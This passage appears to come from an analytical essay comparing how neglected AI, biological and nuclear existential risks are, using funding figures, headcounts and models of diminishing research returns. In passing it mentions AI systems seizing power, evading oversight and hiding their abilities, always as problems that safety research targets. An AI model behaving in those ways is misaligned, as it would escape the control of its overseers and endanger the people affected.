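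Vasco Grilo objected that the right-of-boom argument measures neglect by past spending. Once a nuclear war had started, money could no longer help prevent it, but governments would spend enormous sums on limiting the damage. He assumed a 0.1% chance of full-scale nuclear war in a year and $1 trillion of spending if it happened. That averages $1 billion a year, about 60 times the right-of-boom spending that Founders Pledge had found over a whole decade. Even if money spent in advance is 30 times as effective, the later spending is equivalent to about $33 million a year spent in advance, roughly what philanthropists spend on prevention.

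Ruhl agreed that spending after a catastrophe would probably be high, but doubted that it could replace preparation. A nuclear war could escalate faster than funders or officials can act, and might destroy the financial system they would use to send money. New ways of producing food take years to develop, and military policy changes slowly. Another defender suggested that early spending might be thousands of times as effective as later spending, because money could not set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow after a nuclear strike.

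Grilo's calculation understates his objection. Damage limitation is useful only if a war happens, and in that case the full $1 trillion arrives, not an average of $1 billion. At his discount of 30, that money would equal $33 billion of early work, compared with the $16.7 million that philanthropists have provided. Even at a discount of 3,000, it would equal $333 million, or 20 times the early work. If returns are logarithmic and late money can pay for the same things, an extra dollar today adds far less than one would expect from the small current budget.

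Ruhl's reply therefore works better for particular projects than for right-of-boom work as a whole. Money can still buy some emergency food after a crisis starts, but American and Chinese officials would no longer have years to discuss what each side would take as a signal to stop. Similarly, a government can pay for vaccine trials after a pandemic starts, but by then it is too late to screen the DNA order that the attacker used. The institute should ask of each project whether anyone could still do it once the crisis had begun.

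### How the parts change the ranking

These figures are invented. The second column gives the part of each existential risk that the work addresses, in percentage points. If returns are logarithmic and all the work is equally tractable, the last column is proportional to the second divided by the third.

| Work | Risk addressed (percentage points) | Researchers | Relative value of the next researcher |
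|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, as a whole** | **10** | **1,000** | **10** |
| Controlling AI systems | 7 | 950 | 7.4 |
| Preventing seizures of power with AI | 3 | 50 | 60 |
| **Biological, as a whole** | **3** | **600** | **5** |
| Surveillance, vaccines and treatment | 1.5 | 550 | 2.7 |
| Blocking the spread of any pathogen | 1.5 | 50 | 30 |
| **Nuclear, as a whole** | **1** | **400** | **2.5** |
| Preventing first use | 0.6 | 390 | 1.5 |
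| Limiting a war after first use | 0.4 | 10 | 40 |

Nuclear war ranks last as a whole, with a quarter of AI's value. Yet the next researcher does four times as much good on limiting a nuclear war as the figure for AI as a whole would suggest. If a risk p with r researchers has parts p₁, p₂ and so on, with r₁, r₂ and so on working on them, then

$$\frac{p}{r} = \sum_i \frac{r_i}{r} \times \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

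The value for a whole risk is thus an average of the values for its parts, weighted by how many people work on each. This average is the right figure for a newcomer assigned to a part at random, with probability proportional to the number of people already working on it, but an institute can choose which part to work on.

However, the group should compare the best part of one risk with the best part of another, and AI still comes first in that comparison, while nuclear war moves from third place to second. The neglected area of nuclear work is also small. If all ten researchers joined it, they would double the number of people there, and their advantage over ten researchers spread across AI in proportion to its present staff would fall from a factor of 4 to about 2.8.

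The ranking of parts within a risk depends on details that matter less when ranking whole risks. If a tenth of the work on preventing first use also helps to limit a war, the neglected part has the equivalent of 49 researchers instead of 10, and its value falls from 40 to about 8, below the average for AI. Alternatively, a 90% chance that nobody can control escalation would reduce the value from 40 to 4.

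Critics of neglectedness also point out that people can make almost anything look neglected by defining it narrowly enough. Many charities help the poor, but perhaps none helps one particular poor person. Helping that person then looks like an entirely neglected cause, even though it does no more good per dollar than helping any other poor person. An institute could likewise divide nuclear escalation into smaller and smaller topics until it found one that nobody was working on.

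Dividing a topic into narrower ones doesn't create value if the institute divides the risk in the same proportion as the researchers. If it splits the work on limiting a nuclear war into ten equal topics, each has one researcher and 0.04 percentage points of risk, so the value of the next researcher is still 40. A narrower topic is a better choice only if its share of the risk is larger than its share of the useful work, including work done under another name.

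## Whose effort counts, and how much each risk receives

In 2014 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, left nuclear security off its list of the most promising global catastrophic risks to work on because it considered the field crowded, with foundations spending tens of millions of dollars a year on it. Biosecurity ranked first on that list, although the US government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012.

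Berger, who drew up the list, mainly counted foundations. He knew of only one in the United States active in biosecurity, and it gave little. He thought the source of the money could matter because governments and foundations have different incentives and constraints, and because a small amount of philanthropy might influence a much larger amount of public spending.

Biosecurity would have looked less crowded than nuclear security even in a count of all money, since the US government spends tens of billions of dollars a year on its nuclear forces. The choice of which money to count mattered more for AI, which Berger ranked third, after research on artificially cooling the planet. He knew of no foundation funding above the single-digit millions for either AI or biosecurity, so the two fields were about equally crowded when only foundation money was counted. With government money included,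 biosecurity was hundreds of times as crowded as AI. Berger himself hesitated about AI for another reason: most AI researchers did not seem to think powerful autonomous systems were a substantial risk.

Open Philanthropy (2015) again ranked biosecurity first and put AI in a second tier, alongside geomagnetic storms and geoengineering. It now called AI risk highly important, but could not tell how crowded the field was or which projects would still need money, because few researchers worked on it and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million. That sum was 0.2% of what the US government had spent on biosecurity in 2012, so it could make AI look crowded only to someone comparing philanthropic budgets.

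### How the same funder divides its money now

Coefficient Giving now gives about five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it gave $168 million to AI in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to give more than $1 billion in 2026. This funding covers technical safety research, security and bringing new people into the field. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, which would come to roughly $200 million over the full year. Both budgets grew about sixfold over this period, while the ratio between them stayed between 5 and 6.

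Berger, now the funder's chief executive, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he at first doubted AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In the letter, written in March, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. But in August alone the funder committed $352 million to AI, as much as in the whole of 2025. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the funder also expects a wave of new donations, much of which depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public.

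The funder has traditionally tried to equalize marginal returns, so that another dollar does about the same good in each of its funds. Under logarithmic returns and equal tractability, a funder that supplies most of the money in both AI risk and biological risk would equalize returns with a five-to-one split if it considered AI risk five times as large. By Ord's estimates, AI risk is three times as large. The funder's actual split is only rough evidence of what it believes, because the split also depends on which proposals arrive and how much time the staff have to investigate them. Berger says the funder now pays less attention to marginal trade-offs and more to starting organizations that ought to exist.

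These sums are also commitments rather than annual spending. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, a research group, is to receive $68 million over three years. If the typical grant lasts two years, $1 billion of commitments pays for about $500 million of work a year.

### Money and people for each risk

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated private funding for nuclear security at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. Toma expected it to settle near $42 million after the MacArthur Foundation's exit, because Longview Philanthropy, a group that advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million a year. Much of that money never arrived because it was expected to come from a foundation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed. Longview had only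 about $500,000 to allocate to nuclear policy in 2023.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) gives the most recent figures. In January the foundation announced grants to 20 organizations, ranging from $300,000 to $800,000. Eight of the organizations were chosen through a new consortium that includes Founders Pledge and Longview. Carnegie is the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, so the size of this round suggests that the whole field still receives only tens of millions of dollars a year. The calculations below use $40 million a year.

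Biological risk has one dominant philanthropic funder and several much smaller ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, allocated $34 million in 2025, including about $2.6 million to biosecurity and about $29 million to AI. Some newer grants cover both subjects. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) describes a project to test how well AI systems' benchmark scores predict what they can do in a real biology laboratory.

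The British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The credits are worth their face value only if the laboratory would otherwise have bought them. The American figure of $5 billion is 14 years old and includes preparation for natural outbreaks, so we can conclude from it only that governments spend billions.

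A September 2025 count of AI safety organizations found about 620 people doing technical work and 490 doing policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, a total of roughly 1,100, up from 400 in 2022. About 110 of them worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and about 135 at the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the equivalent American centre.

The count is too high for some groups and too low for others. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, of whom perhaps a quarter work on advanced AI. It includes 10 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, though a member of the centre would have said 18, and it omits several Chinese groups and most academics. If the field kept growing at the rate of the previous three years, it would have about 1,700 people by the end of 2026.

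Spending by AI companies is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate their computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. The 6% is a share of research computing and excludes salaries.

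An outsider can't convert the 6% of research computing into dollars. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), but that sum covers future purchases and includes the computers that will serve customers. If the company used $10 billion of computing a year for research, 6% would be $600 million, more than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year.

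| Risk | Philanthropy | Government | Industry | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Over $1 billion (2026 forecast, Coefficient Giving's safety, security and field-building grants); $29 million (2025, Survival and Flourishing Fund) | About 135 staff (2025, British, European and American bodies) | About 110 staff (2025, four companies); 6% of Anthropic's research computing (one week, July 2026) | About 1,100 (2025, including the company and government staff) |
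| Biological | Over $150 million (first part of 2026, all Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants); $2.6 million (2025, Survival and Flourishing Fund) | About $5 billion (2012, US, including natural outbreaks); £100 million (2026, British laboratory) | Up to £200 million in credits and model access (2026, same laboratory) | About 325 (2025, estimated from Coefficient Giving's $65 million) |
| Nuclear | $47 million a year (2014–2020, all private grants); perhaps $30 million (2024) | $63.4 billion a year (2022 report, US nuclear forces) | No separate figure | About 200 (estimated from $40 million a year) |

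The estimated headcounts for biological and nuclear risk assume that each $200,000 a year in grants pays for one person. They could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and they exclude government employees.

### Weighting effort by relevance

Adding up a row of the table would treat a dollar spent on a missile submarine like a dollar spent on a hotline between two capitals. Relevance-weighted effort instead counts each dollar or person by how much it helps with the existential part of the problem:

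$$r = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

Here e is the amount of one kind of effort, and w is its relevance compared with work aimed directly at the existential risk. A weight of 1 means a dollar of the other work replaces a dollar of the institute's, and a weight of 0 means the other work does not affect the institute's opportunities.

Most of the $63.4 billion that the US government spends on nuclear forces deserves a weight near zero. As Toma points out, governments pursue narrow national security goals, which can conflict with the interests of humanity. But some of the money probably pays for systems that prevent accidents or unauthorized launches. If 1% of the budget were fully relevant, that would be $634 million, about 16 times what philanthropists give to reduce nuclear risk. A small error in the weight given to this budget therefore matters more than a careful count of foundation grants.

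Some military spending may make nuclear war more likely. A new weapon that shortens the time for decisions, for example, increases the probability of war, so it belongs in the estimate of the risk's size. It neither does any of the institute's work nor undoes the work of others. Giving such spending a negative weight in the total effort would be a mistake, because it would make the field look more neglected and could produce a total below zero.

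Philanthropic money also needs to be weighted by relevance. Of Carnegie's $8.2 million, $600,000 went to Harvard for research on deterrence, non-proliferation and the future of nuclear policy, and $300,000 went to the Outrider Foundation for training journalists. Three grants deal directly with stopping a limited nuclear war from growing: $385,000 for wargames at the Atlantic Council, $400,000 for policy work at New America and $450,000 for a simulation platform at Search for Common Ground. An institute planning to study escalation should give these three, about 15% of the round, much more weight than the rest. They also show how quickly funding for a small topic can grow, since Founders Pledge had earlier found only one grant explicitly for research on controlling escalation.

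80,000 Hours usually avoids weights by counting only direct effort, from people who deliberately work on a problem. It accounts for indirect effort in the solvability score, because doubling direct effort achieves less when most progress comes from elsewhere. Either method should give about the same answer if the institute uses it for both neglectedness and solvability. Mixing the methods causes errors, for example if the institute counts only the few hundred people who work on nuclear risk for foundations, but judges solvability by imagining that the whole world's effort doubles.

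### The dispute between Todd and Grilo

In early 2024, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, talked to more than 25 people about gaps in work on catastrophic risk. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), he gave nuclear security as an example of a field short of money, with almost nothing coming from the effective altruism community and perhaps $30 million in total from philanthropists.

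Vasco Grilo replied that philanthropists provide only a small part of the relevant money. 80,000 Hours had guessed that the world spends between $1 billion and $10 billion a year on preventing nuclear war. Grilo treated those figures as the ends of a 90% range, assumed a lognormal distribution, and calculated an average of $4.04 billion. The $47 million from philanthropists was about 1.2% of that, so total spending would hardly change if every foundation left the field.

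The two counts give an institute very different estimates of how much a fall in funding raises the value of the next dollar. Under logarithmic returns, if only philanthropy counts, a fall in philanthropic funding from $47 million to $30 million makes the next dollar 57% more valuable. If the total is $4.04 billion, the same $17 million loss makes it about 0.4% more valuable.

Ruhl thought the larger total was misleading. He suspected that it included reactor safety and perhaps maintenance of the weapons themselves, most of which has little to do with preventing nuclear war. He compared this to adding up spending on AI ethics and on making AI more capable, then concluding that AI safety isn't neglected. In one database of peace and security funding, the largest single grant under "nuclear issues" paid for storing spent reactor fuel in Maryland. Ruhl suggested instead adding up the budgets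 of the government offices that do relevant work. The State Department bureau responsible for arms control had a budget of $31.2 million in 2013, about as much as philanthropists give now.

Grilo answered that most of the disputed items are relevant to nuclear war. More nuclear-armed countries make war more likely, fissile material is needed to build weapons, and faulty systems could cause an accident. He also objected to weighting spending by its cost-effectiveness, since people use neglectedness to estimate cost-effectiveness.

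The circularity he describes is real, but an institute can judge relevance without it. It can see that a grant for storing reactor fuel contributed nothing to a crisis hotline, without estimating how much either one reduces the risk of war. It should still count a government's hotline programme, even if the programme was expensive, because the hotline exists and a second one would add less.

Grilo's average also slightly overstates how crowded the field is because, as Cotton-Barratt noted, one should average the reciprocal of effort. For Grilo's curve, doing so lowers the effective effort from $4.04 billion to about $2.5 billion and raises philanthropy's expected share from 1.2% to 1.9%. This correction is too small to settle the dispute. Giving the government money a relevance weight of a tenth would have a much larger effect, raising philanthropy's share to about 10%.

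Neither Todd nor Grilo based the choice among risks on these totals. Todd leaned towards thinking that AI and the worst pandemics were still more pressing than nuclear war. He added that Open Philanthropy's staff might have good reason to skip small nuclear grants, because they could spend the time on larger grants elsewhere. Grilo preferred to compare the cost-effectiveness of particular projects.

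There is also a case for counting philanthropy separately even if governments do similar work, because only independent groups can lobby a government to change its nuclear policy or arrange a private meeting that neither side wants to sponsor officially. The relevant effort may be close to Todd's figure for such projects, but it is closer to Grilo's for research that a defence ministry would readily buy.

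### Company and academic work on AI

Much of what AI companies call safety work fixes ordinary product faults and helps them keep customers. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people may do little to prevent an AI system from seizing power. An institute that gave all such work full weight would conclude that AI risk is far less neglected than it is.

Commercial motives can produce relevant research. A cleaning robot rewarded for removing dust might throw out dusty valuables or tear open the sofa to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy that robot, so its developer has to find a better way to convey what people want, which is a version of the alignment problem. Companies have a similar reason to make systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. An AI model that reads X-rays well in one hospital may fail in another, and its maker would then lose the sale.

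People disagree about whether these solutions carry over to much more capable systems. A method that works only while people can check the results would be enough for a cleaning robot but might fail for an AI system that understands its task better than its supervisors do. A sceptic would therefore give little weight to commercial work on today's systems, and more to research inside companies on controlling systems that try to evade oversight.

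The same question applies to universities, where many more people study machine learning than work at safety organizations. One AI safety researcher guessed some years ago that people with a deliberate focus on existential safety did about 70% of the useful work. If that share still held in 2025, everyone else would have added the equivalent of about 470 people to the 1,100 counted that year, for a total of about 1,570.

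Another commentator on the same question was much less sure, and thought that research done without existential risk in mind might lose anywhere from 10% to 98% of its usefulness. If 5,000 academics worked on topics close to AI safety, they would count as 4,500 people at one end of that range and 100 at the other. Adding the 1,100 other people already counted would bring total effort to either 5,600 or 1,200 people, and the next researcher's value would differ by a factor of nearly five between the two cases.

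Biology and nuclear policy also have academics working on related problems. If universities increased the effort on every risk by half, the ratios between the fields would stay the same. Academic work changes the ranking only when it adds proportionally more to one field's effort than to another's. That could well be true of vaccines and disease surveillance, which large medical research programmes also support.

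### Which comparisons reverse

A narrow count includes only philanthropic money for 2026: about $1 billion for AI, $200 million for biological risk and $40 million for nuclear risk. A wide count includes everything governments and companies spend under the same general heading. For nuclear risk that is at least $63.4 billion, and for biological risk about $5.2 billion if the 2012 government figure still holds. For AI the total is $3 billion, assuming that companies and governments spend $2 billion on safety.

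The table below compares these effort ratios with the break-even ratios from Ord's estimates and from the 2022 forecasts of extinction. In each pair, the first risk is the better choice if the effort ratio is below the break-even ratio.

| Pair | Effort ratio, narrow count | Effort ratio, wide count | Break-even ratio (Ord; experts; superforecasters) | Where the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
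| AI to biological | 5 | 0.6 | 3; 3; 32 | Ord and the experts: biological first in the narrow count, AI in the wide one |
| AI to nuclear | 25 | 0.05 | 100; 5.5; 5.1 | Experts and superforecasters: nuclear first in the narrow count, AI in the wide one |
| Biological to nuclear | 5 | 0.08 | 33; 1.8; 0.16 | Experts and superforecasters: nuclear first in the narrow count, biological in the wide one |

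Six of the nine comparisons reverse between the wide and narrow counts. The wide count gives the order AI, biological, nuclear on all three sets of figures. The narrow count puts biological risk first on Ord's figures and nuclear risk first on the other two. In the three comparisons that don't reverse, one risk is so much larger that crowding can't make up the difference. AI and biological risk both stay ahead of nuclear war on Ord's figures, and AI stays ahead of biological risk on the superforecasters' figures.

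The ranking under the wide count depends little on the assumed $2 billion for AI safety. On Ord's figures, total spending on AI safety would have to exceed about $15 billion before biological risk ranked above AI risk.

On the narrow count, AI would have ranked ahead of nuclear war in 2024. Coefficient Giving's AI grants were then about four times the $40 million assumed for nuclear risk, which is below the break-even ratio of 5 from both groups of forecasters. AI now receives 25 times as much as nuclear risk, so nuclear war ranks ahead of AI, although the forecasts have not changed.

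Neither count is a good guide by itself. The narrow one gives a government vaccine programme a weight of 0, and the wide one gives a nuclear submarine a weight of 1. It is more useful to find the weight at which two risks come out equal.

On Ord's figures, the next dollar does equal good in AI and biological risk when biological risk receives a third as much effort as AI. If only philanthropy counts for AI, its effort is $1 billion, so the break-even level for biological risk is $333 million. Philanthropists already supply $200 million of that. Government biosecurity spending would have to contribute the other $133 million, which is 2.7% of its $5 billion total. If each government dollar counts for more than 2.7% of a philanthropic dollar, the next dollar should go to AI.

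Company work on AI raises this threshold. If half of the assumed $2 billion of company work is relevant, total effort on AI risk is $2 billion, and the government weight at which the two risks are level rises to 9.3%.

The same calculation for AI and nuclear war, with the experts' forecasts and Grilo's $4.04 billion for government work, gives thresholds of 3.5% and 8%. An institute that weights government spending on biosecurity and nuclear risk at 10% would therefore choose AI in both comparisons, while one that weights it at 1% would choose the other risk in each. Few people could say confidently which weight is closer to the truth. The institute would probably learn more from reviewing what a sample of government programmes pays for than from counting foundation grants again.

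### Counting researchers instead of dollars

An institute that already has funding and is deciding where to assign ten researchers may learn more from headcounts than from funding totals. In 2025 AI received about nine times as much philanthropic money as nuclear risk, but the AI safety field had only about 5.5 times as many people as nuclear philanthropy could support. This ratio of people is almost exactly the break-even ratio from the experts' forecasts. The ratio of people between AI and biological risk was about 3.4, slightly above the break-even ratio of 3.

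Excluding the roughly 245 AI safety staff at companies and government bodies, to match the other two estimates, lowers the ratios to 4.3 and 2.6, which puts AI first in both comparisons. The estimates are too rough for such small differences to be conclusive, but AI looks much less crowded by these estimates than by the dollar totals.

Spending and the number of researchers are different measures of effort because money also buys things other than researchers' time. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. Doubling a laboratory's spending on computers doesn't make its next researcher less useful, and may make them more useful. The funder also reports having more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that an additional AI researcher is more valuable than the growth in funding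 alone would imply.

AI safety is mainly short of experienced people. Research fellowships in the field expect 2,000 to 2,500 participants to finish in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed a year earlier, though some will attend more than one programme or leave the field. Organizations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise them. An institute staffed by recent graduates would enter the most crowded part of AI safety. If instead its ten members can each direct a project and train others, it should compare itself with the much smaller number of people who do that work.

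## How fast returns fall as a field grows

Using headcounts to help rank risks requires an assumption about how fast returns fall as a field grows. The comparisons so far assume logarithmic returns, so the next researcher in a field 20 times larger achieves a twentieth as much. That assumption comes from a model of problems of unknown difficulty, and real fields may not follow it.

A more general rule lets marginal value fall as a power of the effort R:

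$$\text{marginal value} \propto \frac{1}{R^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent α measures how fast returns fall. (It is unrelated to the α in Cotton-Barratt's Pareto distribution.) When α is 1, returns are logarithmic. When it is below 0, each researcher adds more than the one before. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which 50 people work on a 1% risk and 1,000 on a 10% risk.

| α | How total benefit grows | Next researcher's value in a field, relative to one 20 times larger | Value on the 1% risk, relative to the 10% risk |
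|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In proportion to effort | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | As the square root: four times the effort, twice the benefit | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | By the same amount with each doubling | 20 | 2 |
| 1.5 | Towards a ceiling | 89 | 8.9 |

The smaller risk ranks first only if α is above about 0.77. If α is 0.5, the next researcher does more than twice as much good working on the larger risk.

The exponent also changes the break-even ratio, which becomes

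$$\frac{r(A)}{r(B)} = \left(\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

if the two fields would be equally tractable at equal size. On Ord's estimates, the ratio between AI and biological risk is 9 when α is 0.5, 3 when it is 1 and 2.1 when it is 1.5. The ratio between AI and nuclear risk falls from 10,000 to 100 to 22. Philanthropists now give AI about 5 times as much as biological risk and 25 times as much as nuclear risk. Counting only that money, AI ranks first at an α of 0.5, second at 1 and last at 1.5, with no change in anyone's view of the dangers.

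### First-rate discoveries

In his book *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources yields the same number of first-rate discoveries. He observed that these discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. If resources double every 15 years and scientists make ten first-rate discoveries in that time, each doubling yields ten discoveries. Rescher explained the pattern by arguing that progress depends on scientific instruments, whose limits researchers must keep overcoming. Cotton-Barratt thought this explanation could apply only in some fields. He had derived the logarithmic pattern from his own model before he came across Rescher's work, so Rescher's observation was a modest test of the model.

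*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the number of all contributors. The logarithmic pattern fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. In those phases, four times as many contributors meant about twice as many first-rate ones, which corresponds to an α of 0.5.

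Suppose a field follows the square-root law until it has 100 people and the logarithmic law after that. As it grows from 50 people to 1,000, the value of the next researcher falls by a factor of about 14, compared with 20 if returns were logarithmic throughout. The 1% risk would still rank above the 10% risk, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Nobody knows at what size a field on existential risk would change from one pattern to the other. Wagner-Döbler also found that the relationship fluctuated a good deal.

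Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress. If historians remember only a limited number of people from each period, the count will level off even when discoveries do not. For nineteenth-century mathematicians, α was about 1 by this measure, but Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns (an α of 0 or less) in their output of new formulas, theorems and axioms.

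An institute has to decide what kind of work reduces the risk it studies. If only a few exceptional ideas can make advanced AI safe, the figure for first-rate work applies. If safety depends on a large volume of competent work, such as testing each new AI system or inspecting each laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, returns may hardly fall.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses more recent data, from drug development. It compares research spending by American drug companies with the number of new drugs the US government approved. It estimates an "effective" number of researchers by dividing spending by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1970 to 2014, this number rose ninefold and approvals per effective researcher fell to a fifth of their 1970 level.

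They made similar comparisons for the whole American economy, computer chips, crops and diseases, and the table gives some of their results. The last column is a rough estimate of α, found by dividing the logarithm of the fall in productivity by the logarithm of the rise in effort. This method uses yearly effort as a stand-in for total effort so far, which is reasonable if effort has grown exponentially.

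| Field | Measure of output | Rise in effort | Fall in output per unit of effort | Rough α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | Growth rate of productivity | 23 times | 41 times | 1.2 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth rate of transistors per chip | 18 times | 18 times | 1.0 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth rate of yields | 23 times | 52 times | 1.3 |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved | 9 times | 5 times | 0.7 |
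| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 5.1 times (publications) | 5.3 times | 1.0 |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 3.5 times (publications) | 1.2 times | 0.1 |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14.1 times (clinical trials) | 4.8 times | 0.6 |

Most of the estimates of α are near 1, but they depend heavily on how the researchers measured effort and which year their data end. For cancer, α is 0.1 when effort means all publications and 0.6 when it means clinical trials. Productivity in drug research was lowest in 2007, after falling elevenfold. Ending the data there, and assuming the same ninefold rise in effort, would make α about 1.1 instead of 0.7.

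Cotton-Barratt noted that it was unclear how much of the decline in drugs per researcher came from companies having already found the easy drugs. A simple count of approvals also gives a minor variation on an old medicine the same weight as a cure.

### Absolute gains and growth rates

Three of the rows measure output as a growth rate, and critics object that this choice produces the result. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, recalculated the figures for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so output per researcher, measured as a growth rate, fell 18-fold. But engineers were adding transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Measured by transistors added, output per researcher rose 64,197-fold,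 and α would be about −3.8.

Guzey and colleagues also argue that the method makes the actual pace of progress irrelevant. Bloom and colleagues used growth rates for chips, which had grown exponentially, and absolute gains for life expectancy, which had risen in a roughly straight line. If an analyst always picks the measure by which progress has been steady, any increase in researchers must appear as a proportional fall in productivity, and the estimate of α is 1 in any field.

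In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and his co-authors said that ideas have no natural unit and that they were studying exponential growth, which underlies rising living standards. They had already suggested in the paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. They also asked whether anyone believed that as many researchers of constant quality were working on chips in 1975 as in 2005. Their critics agree that the numbers were very unlikely to be equal, but that point doesn't answer the objection about units.

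The choice of unit matters less for the US economy. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence that US productivity rises by similar absolute amounts rather than similar percentages. If the yearly gain stayed the same size while research effort rose 23-fold, absolute output per researcher fell 23-fold and α is about 1, close to the 1.2 calculated from growth rates. However, Guzey and colleagues doubt that productivity statistics capture innovation at all, because the statistics leave out most of the value of free services such as internet search.

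For existential risk, the relevant output is the absolute reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and a probability can't fall below zero. Repeating an improvement that makes every chip 10% denser adds more transistors each time, but repeating a safeguard that removes 10% of the remaining risk achieves less each time, taking a 10% risk to 9%, then to 8.1%. If each doubling of effort cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, the absolute gain from further effort falls slightly faster than under logarithmic returns, with an α of about 1.15. If each doubling halves the remaining risk, α is 2. The rise in transistors added per researcher is therefore a poor reason to expect increasing returns here, even if this ratio is the right measure of progress in chips.

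### Crowding now and ideas already used

Returns can fall for two reasons that these long-run comparisons combine. People who work at the same time may duplicate one another's efforts, and people who worked earlier may already have found the easy ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the two in a model of technological progress:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

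A is the level of technology, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. S is the number of researchers, λ reflects crowding among them, β reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and θ is a constant. If λ is ¾, doubling the number of researchers increases a year's progress by 68%. The marginal value of a researcher then falls in proportion to S to the power ¼, so an additional researcher contributes about half as much in a field 20 times larger. The rest of the decline comes from past discoveries, which make new ideas harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that the two effects are hard to separate in data on the whole economy, so ¾ is uncertain.

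*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of present effort. It uses patents matched to American company records from 1977 to 2021 to estimate how many more patents a firm obtained when it raised its own research spending. In the late 1970s, 10% more spending went with 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s it went with 4.8% more. Patents therefore grew as spending to the power 0.26 at first and 0.48 later, which implies that α fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

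They also found that patents per dollar of research rose over four decades, including when they counted only breakthrough patents. On this evidence, companies find ideas as easily as before, but their research produces less economic growth for other reasons. The estimates are not causal, and patents cover only a narrow range of ideas. Few discoveries that reduce the risk of nuclear war would be patented.

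Which risk looks more crowded could depend on whether we count present or past effort. AI safety has about 5.5 times as many people as nuclear philanthropy can support. But if 200 people had worked on nuclear risk for 40 years, they would have supplied 8,000 researcher-years. The AI safety field grew from 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, supplying fewer than 3,000 researcher-years in that time. If past discoveries are what make new ones harder, nuclear risk is the more crowded field. However, some of the old nuclear work dealt with a rivalry between two powers and is out of date now that nine countries have nuclear weapons.

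### Increasing returns in young fields

In a very young field, the next researcher may achieve more than the last one. Early researchers often have to build tools before anyone can make much progress. For example, a reliable test of whether an AI system is hiding its abilities would help everyone who later tries to stop systems from doing so. A field needs enough people to review one another's work and train newcomers. Political campaigns can also have increasing returns, as with the bill that needed 51 votes.

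Economists have reason to expect increasing returns to disappear in a competitive market, because a company whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and will expand until its costs stop falling. Nothing similar pushes a research field to its best size, because donors rarely know that their next dollar would achieve more than the last. A field that depends on donations could therefore remain too small for a long time.

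Direct evidence is scarce. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used a survey of German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns at some group sizes and at least constant returns at others, so some groups would have been more productive per person if they had been larger. This supports keeping a small team together, but a group can be too small even in an already crowded field.

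Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of cancer research as a whole rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell steeply, from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. They suggest that ideas in some areas may become easier to find before they become harder. But as Guzey and colleagues point out, this measure of productivity is higher when more people have cancer. More people got cancer during those years, which may partly explain the early increase.

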